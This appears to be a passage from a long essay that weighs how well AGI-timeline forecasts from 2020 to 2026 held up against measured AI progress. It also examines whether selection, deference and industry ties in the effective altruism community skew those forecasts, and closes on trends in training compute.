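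Large changes in a forecast affect plans more than small ones. A donor might pay for five-year doctorates that start in 2027, so that the graduates begin useful work in 2032. If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, nearly all of them will probably have time to contribute. If it is 2031, they will more likely than not finish too late. A change from 2031 to 2033 would affect the donor's decision much less. On this reasoning, most of the AI Futures Project's quarterly revisions should change few people's plans, but the twenty years between Cotra's first forecast and the dates now common in the movement should change many. The argument that dates matter little is therefore at most a partial defence of the error.

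### From the forecasts of 2020 to those of 2026

Bio Anchors, the movement's best-known forecast, counts against the idea that effective altruists have always expected AI too soon. It used growth rates that were too low, which pushed its dates later, and Alexander notes that its smaller errors had the same effect. It is less clear that the movement did worse than others, since AI researchers gave much the same dates in 2022 and superforecasters gave later ones. The estimates within the movement weren't independent. Karnofsky and Davidson both relied on Cotra's work, so one weak figure about image classifiers affected them all.

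Cotra's forecast of transformative AI also remains open. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post still gives a median of about 2045. If he is right, her first forecast will have been closer than most of those made in 2026. But her estimate of how fast the inputs would grow has already proved wrong.

That failure is no reason to move today's dates even earlier. The AI Futures Project and most other current forecasters already use the faster rates, so moving their dates again would correct for the same error twice.

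A detailed model can depend on one poorly measured number. In 2020 this was the rate of algorithmic progress. In the AI Futures Project's August extrapolation it was how much AI already helps programmers, and an error there could make the dates too early as easily as too late. Even the corrected rate of algorithmic progress may not last. If most efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, as MIT FutureTech found, algorithms will improve more slowly once growth in compute slows.

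## What the resolved predictions show

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the broadest comparison of predictions with results so far. In it, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours compares 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, the heads of AI companies and he himself had expected. He concludes that nearly everyone underestimated the pace. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Only the company heads were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

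### Todd's scorecard

Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the expert panel Todd joined in August 2025. The benchmarks include FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. "Annualised" revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
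| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
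| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Undecided, possibly lower |
| GDP and employment | Todd and most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points rather than odds. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. The odds of solving a FrontierMath problem rose from 0.67 to 15.7 in the first nine months of 2026, which is about four and a half doublings.

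The median expert's error on LiveCodeBench Pro was large, but it looks worse than it is because the benchmark's hard set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% on those problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. It solved five problems, while the experts had in effect predicted two for 2026. Todd's figure of 53% would be eight.

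The time-horizon forecasts show more clearly why people expected too little progress. When LEAP put the question to its members on 20 April 2026, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings. With a little over eight months left in the year, the experts' median forecast implied one doubling about every seven months, which was METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. But the trend had already sped up. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

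Scoring the forecasts in October slightly favours Todd's conclusion. The best score on a benchmark can rise but can't fall, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low before the deadline but can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd's own revenue forecast is in that position. An early count of misses will therefore include too large a share of forecasts that were too low, though this doesn't explain a score of 94% where he expected 32%.

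### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A survey by AI Digest avoids this problem because the deadline for its forecasts has passed. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most were the junior AI professionals described above, who gave early dates for AGI, so their answers are a fair sample of opinion in and around the AI safety community. Epoch AI gives the results.

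| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
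| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks. Their predictions were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. They had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard answered after the announcement.

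The respondents' worst error was on revenue. Part of it came from the survey, which supplied an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. They also expected the public to become much more worried about AI than it did. They correctly thought that OpenAI would probably raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are for cybersecurity and autonomy. They gave only a 30% chance to a rise in the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which also happened.

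Several of the movement's best-known forecasters took part, and Cotra came third. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and badly underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that people like her take high test scores too seriously and overrate AI's usefulness. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's members placed 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Kokotajlo, who was 41st, answered before o3 appeared and ranked eighth among the 138 who did so. The three members' worst answers, on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, were too high. These rankings cover only staff who agreed to publish their names, and Lifland left himself out because he helped decide how the questions resolved.

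In 2025, the respondents closest to effective altruism had a slight tendency to overestimate AI progress on benchmarks, but they still forecast it better than most of the others. The critics' claim that effective altruists overestimate the pace of AI fits 2025 better than 2026.

By contrast, at least one of Cotra's predictions for the end of 2026 appears to have underestimated AI. She listed several things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do, with about 80% confidence in each. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. This autumn's mathematical results make that prediction look badly wrong. Another was to win at the card game *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player. *Hurtling through 2026*, a later check of her predictions, found that the one about the game still held. AI agents had won six of ten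 games at the easiest level and none of 21 two levels higher.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested forecasts over a longer period. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and trying to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

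| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every question. Each question alone favours the experts by about two or four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes are independent, and a model that is better at competition mathematics will probably do better in an exam and at the Olympiad too. The real figure is probably much nearer to the ratio for a single question.

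The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but they were not cautious about all new technology, since they were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and the individual members of both groups did worse than a simple program that extended existing trends.

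The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, collected the forecasters' reasons. Some teams argued that costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting back, and that developers would run out of text to train on. Those who gave higher figures mostly followed Cotra in expecting companies to keep spending more. Two months after the deadline, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had cost more than ten times the median forecast to train. Bio Anchors was much more accurate on this question than the superforecasters.

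The superforecasters made the same sort of error about algorithms. They were asked how much efficiency would improve on image classification, the same narrow measure that misled Cotra. Their range of likely growth was 23% to 58% a year, below even the 68% found in the image study. Many expected such fast growth to slow towards an ordinary rate. That is usually a sensible assumption, and it often works for them on political questions, where dramatic changes are rare.

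### The mathematics forecasts

Forecasters' largest errors were in mathematics. Todd reports that the median respondent to the December 2024 survey of AI researchers expected AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, in about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP put a similar question to 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, but also counted problems that AI "substantially" helped to solve (*Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. The experts disagreed a great deal, and the lower and upper quartiles were 30% and 81%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

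A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that solutions to the equations sometimes break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

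Lean's developers confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code independently and got identical results, according to a Chinese news report, 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). The developers also confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, since a valid proof of a slightly different statement might not prove the hypothesis itself. They then ran the proof through several checkers written by different people.

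In December 2024, researchers' median forecast for such a result was 2054, but it came 21 months later. If they had thought it equally likely in every year, their forecast would imply about a 4% chance of it happening so soon. On the same assumption, the LEAP experts' forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 implies about a 6% chance within a year. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected AI to find producing new ideas much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. That expectation, a milder form of Fodor's argument about benchmarks, was wrong in mathematics.

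The 2054 date also fits badly with the researchers' other answers. In 2023, their median date for machines outperforming people at every task, presumably including proving theorems, was 2047. The surveys were a year apart and had different respondents. But it seems unlikely that researchers had become more pessimistic after a year of rapid progress, so they probably hadn't compared the two questions.

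A few people did expect this. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". In 2020, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and inferred that they would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians took this for a joke, since he had only two data points, and describes the forecast as now conservative. One bold forecast that comes true is weak evidence of skill, because people make so many bold forecasts. But Szegedy extended a trend that others assumed would stop, as did the simple program that beat the tournament's forecasters.

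Kapoor and colleagues describe a wide gap between tasks that are easier and harder for AI. Proofs are also among the easier tasks because a computer can check them, so AI may not advance as quickly in most other work.

### Whether *AI 2027* was too fast

*AI 2027* is the forecast that critics most often call too aggressive, and it contains enough dated predictions to check. The AI Futures Project has graded it twice by comparing how long each development took in reality with how long it took in the scenario. For example, in the scenario OpenAI's valuation rises from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two or three months after publication. The actual rise took until October, so it happened at half the predicted pace or less.

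The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion. The project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

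In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the story's. The rise from 65% may partly reflect a different list of predictions, since they had dropped some older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had risen more slowly than predicted. Revenue has since far exceeded the story's figures. The largest AI company in the story has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion, by Todd's figures. The story's worst error was again about how much attention the public would give AI. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and that AI would speed up research more than it had.

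The story, published in April 2025, has AI taking over all programming at an AI company from about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence by the end of that year, at 33 months. If events move at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, dividing those months by the pace puts the first between March and October 2027 and the second between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. The critics are right that the story was too fast, but so far the delay amounts to months.

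The story used the dates its writers thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later and allow a fairer test. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, at least 57 months after publication, so he expected, on average, no more than about 40% of the story's pace. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, about a year later than in the story, which implies very roughly 70% of its pace. Actual progress has been about as fast as Kokotajlo expected, or a little faster, and about twice as fast as Lifland expected. This comparison is rough, because Lifland may have expected events to follow the story closely at first and then meet obstacles, which could still appear.

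The forecasters graded their own predictions, which is an obvious weakness. Most of the figures are public, but the forecasters had to estimate how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies. They have been fairly strict about this, and lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which made the story look worse.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

These dozens of results amount to far fewer independent tests, because most of the surprises in mathematics, programming and computer use came from the same models and the same advances in training. If the errors on *n* questions have a correlation of *r* with each other, the questions provide as much information about a forecaster's average bias as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions would. With ten questions and a guessed correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or fewer than two.

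The results also depend on the period scored. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions that 352 AI researchers had made in 2016 about 32 milestones and judged them "just right". Through the end of 2025, progress ran at two-thirds of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, and the movement's forecasters had been slightly too optimistic about benchmarks. The case that everyone expects too little progress relies heavily on 2026, an unusually fast year. Todd also belongs to the movement and chose which forecasts to score. But he reports his own worst misses, and the Forecasting Research Institute reached the same conclusion about experts and superforecasters from its own data.

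None of the questions was about AGI, and accuracy on short-term questions has so far revealed little about who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the resolved questions were no more or less worried about humanity's survival than people who did badly. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance.

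One reason is that people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose AGI dates are far apart mainly because Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AI can do real work. A FrontierMath score of 94% should hardly change the forecast of someone who holds Erdil's view. Revenue and AI-assisted work should change it more, because they measure whether people find AI useful, and they too came out higher than most forecasters expected. But that person can also point out that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment.

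Hadshar put the tournament forecasters' estimates of spending and algorithmic progress into a model by Epoch. The model resembles Bio Anchors but estimates the compute requirement from how AI systems improve with scale. Its median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's own estimates and 2065 with the superforecasters'. If a superforecaster had reached the later date this way, and then learned that spending had grown and algorithms had improved as fast as Epoch assumed, they would have to bring their date forward by 29 years.

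But few of them can have reached their dates that way. With their own slow estimates as inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the institute asked them directly. The question defined transformative AI as a rise of more than 15% in world output within one year, and they evidently doubted that any AI would cause that. Their errors about training costs and exam scores are a good reason to trust them less on how quickly AI will gain new abilities, but almost no reason to discount their doubt about economic growth.

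## Whether the community's way of forming beliefs skews its forecasts

Some critics think effective altruists tend to expect AGI too soon because of how the movement recruits people and spreads ideas. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with Samotsvety, made a similar argument in 2023. He mainly criticized very high estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, such as 80% by 2070, but he also doubted that AGI would come soon. He gave about a 40% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that seek power.

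Sempere thought the arguments were lopsided because a small group of clever people had spent years developing the case for worrying about AGI, and no comparable group had done the same for the case against it. A fellow forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics. More people defend Christianity full-time than criticise it full-time, so even a fair-minded listener may find the defenders better prepared. People who think the worry about AI is nonsense usually work on something else, so the best sceptical case may never get written.

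He had also heard people in the movement say that each newcomer doubts the argument for a different reason, and that they could win newcomers over one at a time. If ten sceptics each have a different objection and a practised advocate answers each one separately, all ten may change their minds without anyone having considered the objections together.

One reader replied that an imbalance of effort matters less here because the debate is old. In the reader's view, the imbalance skews the search for arguments much more when people have found only about ten than when they have found a thousand. This is a reasonable reply on whether advanced AI could be dangerous, which people have discussed for decades. It is weaker for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because every new model brings new evidence to interpret.

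### Who joins and who answers

Selection can shift a survey's result toward earlier dates even if every respondent reasons well. Suppose many people study carefully when AGI will arrive and reach different answers. Those who expect it soon are more likely to join a movement that worries about AI and, once they are members, to answer a survey about it.

| Median date for AGI | People who study the question | Share who join | Members | Share of members who answer | Respondents |
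|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 400 | 40% | 160 | 40% | 64 |
| 2038 | 400 | 30% | 120 | 30% | 36 |
| 2045 | 400 | 20% | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 2060 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 2090 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 5% | 1 |

The median answer is 2045 among all 2,000 people, 2038 among the 420 members and 2032 among the 121 respondents. The survey's date is 13 years earlier than the whole group's, even though nobody made a mistake or changed their mind. A pollster who knew the shares could correct for this by giving the one respondent who said 2090 as much weight as 64 of those who said 2032. In practice nobody knows the shares, because people who never joined are hard to find and count.

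AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* analysed an older collection of predictions and found that people working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. This is the gap we would expect if optimists are more likely to go into AGI work. But people who work on AGI may also know more about it, and the two explanations can't be separated using this data.

The 2026 survey of the Summit on Existential Security, whose median date was 2033, drew two objections about who took part. A commenter who writes as titotal pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. The other objection was that people who worry about AI's current harms often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend such a meeting.

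Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, given them memos by some of its most prominent proponents, polled them and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that this outlook accounts for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and threats to humanity's survival. One organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

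Kulveit's complaint was mostly about the survey's questions on priorities, and it casts less doubt on the AGI dates. Another commenter thought the Summit under-represented some groups, including people around Yudkowsky's institute, campaigners for a pause, academic researchers and people at Anthropic. Several of these groups expect AGI at least as soon as the attendees do, so a broader guest list wouldn't necessarily have produced a later date.

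titotal's objection applies directly to the dates, and the survey offers a rough check on it. Attendees with earlier dates did tend to see more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that dates account for about 6% of the variation in estimates of risk. If the link is as weak elsewhere, a meeting that attracts worried people will bring the median date forward only a little. The link may well be stronger elsewhere, though, because a meeting with few unworried people can't show how much later their dates are.

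Selection also affects who continues to identify as an effective altruist. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The people most convinced that AGI is close may be among them, which could make forecasts later in polls of self-described effective altruists and earlier in polls of AI safety workers.

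### Deference to a few forecasters

Most people don't have time to work out their own date for AGI, so they adopt someone else's. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that all of the community's beliefs about timelines came from about ten people. Members who heard the same date repeatedly might count each repetition as new evidence.

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks that learning a well-informed friend expects it by then should double the odds. If three friends reached that belief independently, the odds should double three times, to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. If all three got the belief from the same forecaster, the odds should double only once, to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

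A reader of Clarke's post had encountered such a chain in 2018. More than a dozen people had told the reader that AI was about to reach a certain milestone, but their only reason was that clever people they trusted had said so. The reader traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, but the people repeating his claim had added no evidence to it.

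*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports on a survey Clarke ran in October 2022, which asked people whom they relied on for their timelines. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, followed by Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, with everyone else far behind. The survey probably understates deference, because people like to say they have a view of their own. One commenter admitted that even a view that felt independent owed a lot to having heard Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. Technical arguments can also hide deference, since someone who can't check an argument may accept it because of who made it.

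None of this shows that deference makes dates too early. In October 2022, Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2040 and Kokotajlo's for AGI was 2029, so members' dates depended on which of the two they trusted, and more trusted Cotra. Members who defer also adopt the leading forecasters' errors, and the largest of those in 2020, about how fast algorithms improve, made the dates later.

Another commenter on Clarke's post thought members sometimes treat a sceptic's opinion as evidence for the opposite view. If Gary Marcus says deep learning can't lead to AGI, people who have learned to dismiss him may become more confident that it will. That would make their AGI forecasts earlier for no good reason, though nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

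### Rewards for urgency

Sempere noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety groups are based, often became more worried about AI. He thought the movement's leaders there treated arguments for early AGI as the rational ones, giving newcomers a social reason to find them persuasive. He had also taken part in a rationality camp for young people, and concluded that long periods away from normal life make people more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are true.

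People who move to the Bay Area also meet researchers who work with the newest models, so some may change their minds for good reasons. One person replied to Sempere that the social pressure is real but weaker than the pressure outside the movement, where the idea of AI overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction.

Work on AI safety matters more if AGI is near, so people whose salaries and status depend on that work have a reason to believe it is near. People also have an incentive to make extreme claims. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff said they partly deferred to the most alarmed experts but discounted their estimates, and arrived at about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The staff member recognized that this gives experts a reason to exaggerate, because a higher estimate is still higher after the discount. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but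 hadn't seen anyone act on it.

Planning for early AGI can make sense even for people who think it unlikely. In the discussion under *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, but still focused on the early cases. This focus may add to the bias, because people who spend every working day preparing for early AGI may gradually come to treat it as likely.

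### Ties to AI companies

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, a November article in the magazine AI Frontiers, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. The article is about who should resist the industry, but people with close ties to AI companies might also overestimate how fast AI will advance.

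Effective altruism's ties to Anthropic are now worth a great deal of money. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale made billionaires and multimillionaires of employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement, as Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Some of that money will probably go to organisations in the movement, including ones that assess AI companies. Shareholders in an AI company gain when investors expect rapid progress, and people who hope for their donations have a reason not to contradict them.

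Correct forecasts also partly explain why some people in the movement became rich. Those who expected AI to advance quickly had the most reason to join Anthropic while it was small, and they made their money because AI did advance quickly. That wealth gives their views more influence over what the movement funds next, but their forecasts for the next ten years could still be wrong.

Personal ties are just as close. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. At Open Philanthropy he had led the team that investigated when AGI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. His move is weak evidence of a bias towards early dates, because that team's best-known forecast, Bio Anchors, put transformative AI 30 years away.

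A commenter on Sempere's essay gave a more specific example of influence. While reviewing a careers article for 80,000 Hours, the commenter questioned a line saying that many experts "now" thought existing methods could lead to transformative AI, because no source showed that the number of such experts had risen. Another reviewer, a senior figure at Anthropic, insisted on keeping the line. The article's writer kept it without a source, trusting that people like this reviewer knew the state of the field. The writer later explained that he had also spoken to many other people in AI, and the commenter had always thought the claim was probably right. But readers could not know that it rested partly on the word of someone at an AI company.

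### Pressure towards later dates

Other habits make people give dates that are too late. One commenter on LessWrong accepted that selection pulls the community towards early AGI, but thought stronger forces pull everyone else the other way, because people want to appear sober and not sound like cranks, and most know little about how quickly technology has changed in the past. Kokotajlo has argued that deference made the community's dates later, because people moved away from their own conclusions towards the more respectable ones around them. As weak evidence, he cited an informal poll that asked people for their views with and without taking other people's into account.

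The most respectable AGI forecasts came from Open Philanthropy. Rohin Shah, whose research centre it funded, recalls in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that some communities deferred to it a great deal. He attributes this more to its reputation for careful thinking than to its money, and says people in the rationalist community defer to Yudkowsky in much the same way. Open Philanthropy's staff tried to limit the effect. One of them refused to give Shah an opinion he had asked for, so that grantees wouldn't tailor their views to it, which he found frustrating. The precaution can't have fully worked, because Open Philanthropy was also publishing long reports with dates in them.

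Another participant in that discussion remembers a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

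This is one person's memory of an event whose hosts and details remain secret, so it can't show how common such views were. If it is accurate, people who relied on published forecasts were seeing a sample skewed toward later dates. A reader suggested that in similar cases, forecasters publish a cryptographic hash of their secret forecast, which is a short code computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about a sufficiently long text, but the forecaster can later release the text to prove that it existed when the hash was published.

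### Paying for the opposing case

Two funders tried to correct for one-sided arguments by paying people to change the funders' minds. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* gave a 20% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Anyone whose published analysis moved that figure down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000. A panel of superforecasters would independently review some entries, in case the fund had ignored a good argument it didn't like.

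The thresholds slightly favoured sceptics, because moving from 20% to 10% takes evidence of 2.25 to 1 against AGI by 2043, while moving to 45% takes about 3.3 to 1 in favour. Some readers thought the fund was too cautious to begin with, and one suggested that alarming forecasts don't fit the style of a large, prestigious charity. Another worried that the fund hadn't explained its reasons in enough detail for anyone to rebut them, and would take the lack of a convincing rebuttal as proof that it was right.

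FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would almost certainly never be paid. The forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists entries on both sides, including Marius Hobbhahn's criticism of Bio Anchors, the most important correction to the movement's best-known forecast. Most of the Summit's attendees have since made forecasts above the contest's 45% threshold.

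Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller contest the following year, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. The judges were employees whose estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. They stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to one person's opinions. The contest received 135 entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). One was the essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders with the 0.4% estimate, but they are not among the winners listed in Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

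One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. If investors thought AI would soon make them much richer, or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Rates were too low to suggest that investors expected either outcome soon. This was useful evidence because people don't generally become investors in government bonds out of a belief in AGI, although investors can be wrong too.

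Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, and called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's own views on AI. The superforecasters in that tournament underestimated AI progress by so much that a funder that had fully adopted their view would have made its own forecasts worse.

Schukraft wrote under the contest announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the winners were more sceptical about the dangers than Open Philanthropy was because the contest had looked for the best challenges. The small change in the judges' views could mean that they were closed-minded or that they had already considered the main objections.

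### How much a biased process matters

A biased process makes a group's opinion weaker evidence, but not evidence for the opposite. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and then learns that effective altruists think it likely. If effective altruists would think so 90% of the time when AGI was coming by 2035 and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the person's estimate should rise to about 56%. If selection and social pressure raise the second figure to 80%, the estimate should rise only to about 33%.

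It should still not fall below 30%. A lower figure would be justified only if effective altruists were more likely to predict early AGI when AGI was far away than when it was close, and none of the biases described here would have that effect. Someone who had trusted the community too much should return to the date the other evidence supports, which could be late or early.

The LessWrong commenter who compared the two sets of biases prefers to study the evidence about AI directly, because he thinks it is even harder to guess which bias is stronger and by how much. That is good advice for people who have the time, although Sempere would answer that the community has already filtered the arguments they will find.

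The community's record is also evidence against a constant bias towards early dates, because its forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The biases may have grown stronger since 2020, as more of the movement's members and money went into AI, but at least some of its forecasters underestimated progress again in 2026.

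## What drives growth in computing power, and where it could slow

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Better chips account for only about a quarter of this growth, although people often associate it with Moore's law, the historical trend of transistor density on chips doubling about every two years. Most of the rest comes from companies spending more, so the growth depends more on continued investment than on improvements in chips.

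### The parts of the growth

Several trends contribute to the growth, and they overlap. Buying more chips, for example, takes both money and electricity.

| What grows | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | Current trend |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
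| Electrical capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3-fold | Since mid-2024 |
| Capital spending of five large technology companies | 1.7-fold | Trend in mid-2026 |
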